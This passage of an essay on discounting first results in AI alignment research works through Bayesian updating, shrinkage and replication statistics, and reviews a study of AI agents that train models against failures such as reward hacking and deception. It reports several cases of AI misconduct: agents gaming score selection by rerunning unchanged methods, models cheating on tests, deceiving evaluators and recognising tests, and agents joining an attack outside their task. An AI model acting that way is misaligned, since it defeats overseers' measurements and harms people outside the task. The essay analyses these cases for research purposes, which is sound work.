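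None of these figures estimates how often alignment results are overstated. The replication rates measure whether someone can obtain a result again, and CCS would pass that test. Roger reran it on datasets suited to it and got high accuracy. But an untrained probe also scored well on some of those datasets, and CCS could pick up features other than truth. Repeating the original experiment faithfully would reveal neither problem. McGreivy and Hakim's 79 per cent is more relevant because it counts weak baselines directly. But it covers one area of machine learning where strong conventional methods had existed for decades, and most alignment problems have no such methods to compare against. There appears to be no comparable count for alignment.

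AI agents might eventually make it affordable to repeat the experiments in hundreds of papers with added baselines, but they are not yet reliable enough. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes an agent called Faraday that replicated claims from a number of papers. It also failed on several papers whose results its developers confidently considered sound, and they warn against treating its failures as evidence of problems in the original work.

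A proper count would start from a list chosen without regard to outcome, such as every new alignment method published in a given year. The researchers would fix the baselines and harder settings in advance and test every method the same way. They would need a long list, because if the results of 20 out of 40 methods shrank, the estimated rate would be 50 per cent with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

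## How far to discount a first result

The more often a positive result would appear even if the method didn't work, the less it should change anyone's mind. Checks that take little effort can make such false positives much rarer. Noise and selection need a separate correction because they exaggerate the size of even real effects.

### Updating on a positive result

As an illustration, suppose 100 teams each try a different approach to an alignment problem, and 10 of the approaches work. Before any results arrive, each approach has a 10 per cent chance of working. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the working approaches produce a positive first result, and so do 50 per cent of the others, because the teams compare them only with guessing. A strict baseline cuts the 50 per cent to 10:

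| Comparison | Working approaches with a positive result | Other approaches with a positive result | Chance that a positive result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 9 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 9 ÷ 54, or 17% |
| Strict baseline | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 9 ÷ 18, or 50% |

The general formula is

chance that it works = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the chance before the result, a is how often working approaches succeed in the test, and b is how often the others do. The original experiment raises the estimate by 7 percentage points. The baseline, which might take an afternoon, adds another 33.

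Nobody knows b, the share of failing approaches that pass, exactly, but running a version of the method that cannot have learned anything gives some idea of it, as Roger did with his untrained probes. A strict baseline can also reject approaches that work. If it also cuts a, the share of working approaches that pass, from 90 to 60 per cent, then 6 working approaches and 9 others pass, and the chance that a passing approach works is 40 per cent instead of 50.

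The answer also depends on what "works" means. Suppose the approaches are lie detectors tested on lies told on request, but a detector "works" only if it catches an AI system that lies in pursuit of its own goal. Detectors that would fail at that may still do well on requested lies, say 85 per cent of the time. A positive result then raises the estimate from 10 to about 10.5 per cent. No baseline helps much here, because the score is accurate but has little to do with whether the detector would catch such a system.

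### Shrinkage and selection

A reader who accepts that a method has some effect still has to judge how large it is. Shrinkage moves the observed figure towards what similar methods have achieved, and moves it further when the measurement is noisier:

estimate = prior mean + w × (observed gain − prior mean)

w = (prior spread)² ÷ ((prior spread)² + error²)

The spread and the error are both standard deviations, and the formula assumes that true gains and measurement errors follow bell curves. Suppose similar methods have raised accuracy by 1 point on average, with a spread of 2 points, and a new paper reports a gain of 4 points, with an error of 3. Then w is 4 ÷ 13, or 0.31, and the estimate is 1 + 0.31 × 3, or about 1.9 points. If a second paper reports a gain of 3 points with an error of 1, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 2.6 points, so its method is the better choice despite the smaller reported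 gain.

Reporting only the best of several results inflates the estimate further. Suppose a team tries ten variants of a method, none of which has any effect, and measures each with the same error of 3 points. On average, the best of the ten will show a gain of about 4.6 points. If the team publishes only that variant, readers see an improvement produced entirely by luck. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. Applying the formula above to 4.6 gives 2.1 points, which is still too high because the assumed prior was too optimistic about these variants.

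*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where a manager estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than estimated. In the paper's simplest example, three options are equally good and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average.

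One might expect the problem to vanish when some options really are better than others. It fades more slowly than the paper at first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) explained that a mistake in their simulation had made most of the original figures too low:

| Separation of the true values, in errors | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
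|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a separation of 1, the manager picks the best option nearly three times in four but still overestimates it by about half an error. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the person choosing need not be making bad decisions, even though the accompanying forecast is too optimistic. A researcher can therefore be right to pursue the most promising of ten leads while expecting too much of it based on the pilot study.

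Smith and Winkler recommend shrinkage, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Companies still face the problem in the randomised tests they use to decide which product changes to launch, where estimates for the winning changes tend to be inflated. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem in these tests.

Shrinkage corrects only for random error. If leaked test answers raise every variant's score by 5 points, more questions and repetitions will only give a more precise estimate of the inflated score. A researcher should therefore subtract a good baseline's score before shrinking the remaining gain.

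### What large replication projects found

Psychologists and economists have measured how much published effects shrink when someone repeats the experiment. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies and found effects averaging about half their original size. Camerer and colleagues (2018) found about the same average when they repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. They estimated that about two-thirds of the original effects were real, and that the real ones were about 71 per cent as large as first published. Multiplying the two gives about 48 per cent, so the halving came from both false positives and exaggerated estimates of real effects.

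Halving is a reasonable default for an alignment result that resembles those experiments in having few observations, a single run and some freedom in what to report. For example, the Atari scores in the first paper on human feedback came from one training run per game. Halving is a poor default for most of the other results. CCS was tested on ten whole datasets, and a faithful repeat would probably give nearly the same averages, so halving them would be too harsh. But those averages may deserve a discount of almost 100 per cent as evidence about eliciting what a model knows and people don't. Halving the 2017 result on human feedback would have made the estimate less accurate, since the method later achieved much more.

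### Checks in order of cost

Five checks cover most of the ways in which first results have misled people. For a detector that picks out a language model's lies with 95 per cent accuracy, they might look like this:

1. **Untrained and simple baselines (hours).** Replace the detector's weights with random numbers and score it again. Then see how well the length of the answer does by itself.
2. **Random examples (a day).** Draw 50 answers at random, read them all and publish them. Plot the results for every question as well as the average.
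3. **A distracting feature (days).** Add something conspicuous that has nothing to do with lying, such as an expert's endorsement of a randomly chosen answer, and see whether the detector follows it.
4. **Unfamiliar data (weeks).** Collect lies of a different kind, for example about the model's own actions instead of trivia. This takes longer because somebody has to establish which answers are lies.
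5. **A test by outsiders (months).** Give the detector to a team that had no part in building it, and let that team choose the tests.

Running the baseline before the outside test saves a lot of work, though the times here are rough guesses. Suppose a baseline takes a day and eliminates 4 results in 10, while an outside test takes 60 days and eliminates 5 in 10. For ten results, running the baseline first takes 10 + 6 × 60 = 370 days, compared with 600 + 5 × 1 = 605 days if the outside test is first.

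The easiest checks are not always the most important. Weak-to-strong generalisation would easily pass the first two, but its problems appeared only when the experimenters made the supervisor's mistakes easy to imitate, which is the third kind of test. Even a method that passes all five may fail at the hard part of the problem if nobody has data on that part.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

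*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a good study to try these checks on because it is recent, makes large claims and already includes several of the checks in its design. In the study, AI agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, with five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 working in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, devised training methods, and trained a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour per attempt. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test data.

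Each attempt was scored on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the evaluation measured what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the attempt had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, an attempt that closes 90, 90 and 10 per cent of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. If an attempt makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

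The table gives the best score for each failure, from Chen and colleagues, with the separate benchmark that the agents never saw:

| Failure | Gap closed | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Choices in text adventures |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | New situations that reward deception |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | Tasks that involve using tools |
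| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | 67% | A different family of disguises |
| Social bias | 60% | Stories with new occupations |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under a different law |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same collection |
| Hallucination (claims the source doesn't support) | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Users who press a false assumption |

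The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten unseen benchmarks. The methods the team selected for further testing also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They beat the untrained model in almost every comparison under Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and then judges the conversation.

The gaps in the table are measured from an untrained model, so they include whatever a standard published remedy would have achieved. That could be a lot, since the agents relied heavily on the literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on earlier work. For power seeking, 95 per cent used an established technique for learning from preferences. Applying the standard remedy once, without any search, would show how much the agents' 150 or so attempts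 had added.

For the study's main comparison of this kind, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost about $130 over that time, excluding computing for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

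However, the agents saw their scores and tried again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never found out how it had done. Selection also favoured the agents. If human and machine ideas were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the best of 150 would still beat the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and decline to treat the result as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on the model's general abilities, so the best human idea there was not hard to beat.

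The study reports all ten failures, including the weak result for sycophancy, which is better practice than showing only the best few. However, for each failure the team chose the model with the most room to improve. That is sensible for finding out whether a method can work, but a developer whose model is already fairly well behaved should expect smaller gains.

Some agents deliberately exploited selection by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of those were such reruns, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One rerun reached the top three for the failure it targeted, though none of the flagged attempts became a reported method.

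**Distractions and shortcuts.** A model can score well on jailbreaks by refusing everything, or on deception by contradicting whatever the user says. Using several benchmarks makes such shortcuts harder, and when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over. The best method for reducing deception also addressed shortcuts in its training data. It planted a false statement in one text and a true statement in an otherwise identical one, and trained the model to correct the first and accept the second. The texts differed only in whether the statement was true, as CCS's contrast pairs were supposed to.

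The check on general abilities rejected a method only if a score fell by more than chance could plausibly explain. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a score could drop by up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The fix for reward hacking, the most successful in the table, also lowered the maths score by 10 points. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but if the training had no effect on following instructions, the probability of ten falls in ten tries would be about 1 in 1,000. The ten results are not fully independent, because they use the same questions and some share a starting model, but a real loss of ability is still a more likely explanation than chance.

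The study's evidence is strongest on unfamiliar data. The agents never saw the held-out benchmarks, and the team used Petri only after it had selected a method for testing, so the audit scores in these experiments are free of the winner's curse. But the new data were fairly close to the old by design. Each unseen benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the others, so a method developed for lies told under pressure was tested on new pressures but not on lies told on instruction. The study also didn't test whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks.

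In a more ambitious experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit throughout, so the 65 per cent is the best of many tries on the test itself. It also covers only the ten failures, while production training has to deal with everything else as well.

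All the published results come from the original team, which used Claude models as researcher, code monitor, auditor and judge. The code and benchmarks are public, so other groups can repeat the work with different judges.

The team seems to have narrowed its claims over time. The August PDF describes the agents as "preserving" general ability, while the blog version by Chen and colleagues uses "largely preserving". The study has also appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. This is apparently the later title, and it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure. In a summary, Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals".

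So the claim in the narrower title needs only a modest discount. The methods reduced the measured failures on new tests and larger models, though they made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Readers have learned very little about whether agents can fix failures that nobody can measure, because the agents would have had nothing to optimise without a benchmark. Chen and colleagues list this first among the ways their approach could fail.

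### Proxies and shared errors

Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on many alignment studies to make up for the weakness of any single one can go badly wrong. Each study measures only a proxy, so someone must judge what the results imply and combine those judgements into an overall estimate of whether the next system is safe. The errors in the judgements are likely to be correlated, because the studies share methods and assumptions.

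Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new system isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, but that all rest on the same theory of how such systems behave. We can use the updating formula to illustrate how much this could matter, starting again from 10 per cent. As in the weak comparison above, each paper has a 90 per cent chance of reporting a positive result if the claim is true and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't. If the papers are independent, ten positive results raise the estimate to about 98 per cent. If they share a flaw that means one positive result guarantees the other nine, the estimate rises only to 17 per cent. The ten papers look the same in both cases, and each may be accurate about its own experiment.

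AI systems that do alignment research could make this worse. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes because they have the same training, and they can produce more papers than people can read. Training on human approval also removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physics recovered from mistaken ideas such as the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, because later experiments exposed them. Alignment researchers may not get that chance if they discover a mistake only when a dangerous system is released.

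It might help to map explicitly which pieces of evidence depend on which, as safety engineers sometimes do. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent chooses the papers, the result depends entirely on its choice. Agents could also be tested on research questions that people answered too recently for the answers to be in the agents' training data. These steps wouldn't fully solve the problem, but the tests would at least show how often the agents' conclusions are wrong.

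Chen and colleagues point out that the argument applies less to the August study than to most automated research, because the study used a benchmark rather than a person's opinion to determine which methods succeeded. But the argument applies fully to the next step, inferring from ten improved benchmarks that a system is safe.

### The case that alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper on human preferences who now works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He had been nervous in early 2025, when models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and deceiving evaluators. By the end of the year, Anthropic's automated audits showed large improvements from one release to the next, and models from OpenAI and Google had improved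 too. Simple measures (a modest amount of new training data and some changes to the rewards) had almost eliminated one class of failures, in which a model acting as an agent turns against its users.

Leike's evidence comes from production models over several releases, so it is much better than a single paper on a toy problem. He also considered an obvious alternative explanation, that the models had merely learned to recognise tests. When Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had encouraged this in Claude Opus 4.5, the model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less.

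Leike cautions that current work is alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He says that aligning systems beyond that point remains unsolved, and he reports little progress on tasks that are hard to judge, even though his team spent much of 2025 on them. He is optimistic because he thinks people need only build an AI researcher about as good as themselves and trustworthy enough to take over the rest of the work. He expects them to be able to check such a system because alignment research is their own field.

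Bowkis and colleagues doubt that last step. They expect people to make mistakes when judging what a set of experiments implies about a future system, and experts have often misjudged research in their own fields. Leike suggests having models replicate the most interesting findings many times. That would easily eliminate lucky results, but replications by the same model would all share its systematic mistakes. He also lists PGR among the measures that make progress in alignment research visible, but Wen and colleagues found that a method that sharply raised PGR made no clear difference in production.

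Others accept that the measures have improved but are less hopeful. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have also become better aligned on several measures, but judges the improvement too slow for the rising stakes. Großmann (2026) goes further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, arguing that no one can guarantee how a system will behave across open-ended conditions. He draws on proofs that checking such guarantees is computationally intractable or impossible in general. He acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that narrow, well-specified goals remain achievable. His argument is therefore more about certainty than tractability, since a developer could solve most of a problem without being able to prove it.

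He also cites METR, which evaluates AI systems, on the 2026 attack in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. OpenAI's models had been among those whose audit scores impressed Leike, though he said he could not speak to whether other companies' models recognise when they are being tested. The incident shows that serious failures can occur outside audits even while audit results improve, though it doesn't refute the trend he described.

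### When a discounted result deserves a follow-up

A low probability that a first result will hold up is a reason not to build a research programme on it, but it can be a good reason to investigate it a little further. If everyone ignored first results until someone else had confirmed them, they would never be confirmed.

Take the 54 positive results from the weak comparison, of which 9 are right. As an illustration, suppose that developing an approach fully costs 40 researcher-months, and that success is worth 200. At a 17 per cent chance, developing it straight away has an expected value of

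0.167 × 200 − 40 = −7 researcher-months

so a sensible reader would drop it. Now suppose a strict baseline costs 2 researcher-months. All 9 working approaches pass it, along with 9 of the other 45, so a third of the results pass and those have a 50 per cent chance of working. Developing one of these is worth 0.5 × 200 − 40 = 60. The expected value of running the baseline first, then developing only what passes, is

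⅓ × 60 − 2 = 18 researcher-months

The test makes it worthwhile to pursue a lead that otherwise wouldn't be, and it would be worth running if it took anything less than 20 researcher-months. Testing all 54 results takes 108 researcher-months, and the policy gains 972 after subtracting that time. A reader who dismisses every result with less than a 20 per cent chance of working gains nothing and misses all nine approaches that work.

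A test has value only if it could change what someone does. If success were worth 60 researcher-months instead of 200, even an approach that passed would have an expected value of 0.5 × 60 − 40 = −10, so there would be no reason to run the baseline. The test must also be fair. If a hurried team sets up the new method badly and wrongly rejects 3 of the 9 working approaches, the value of testing each result falls from 18 to about 9 researcher-months. That is still positive, but those three approaches may never be tried again, because few people return to a method that has publicly failed.

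In 2017 a reader could have found plenty of reasons to dismiss learning from human preferences. Another came in 2019, when models trained this way copied their summaries from the source text. The researchers changed how they worked with their raters and tried again instead of abandoning the method.
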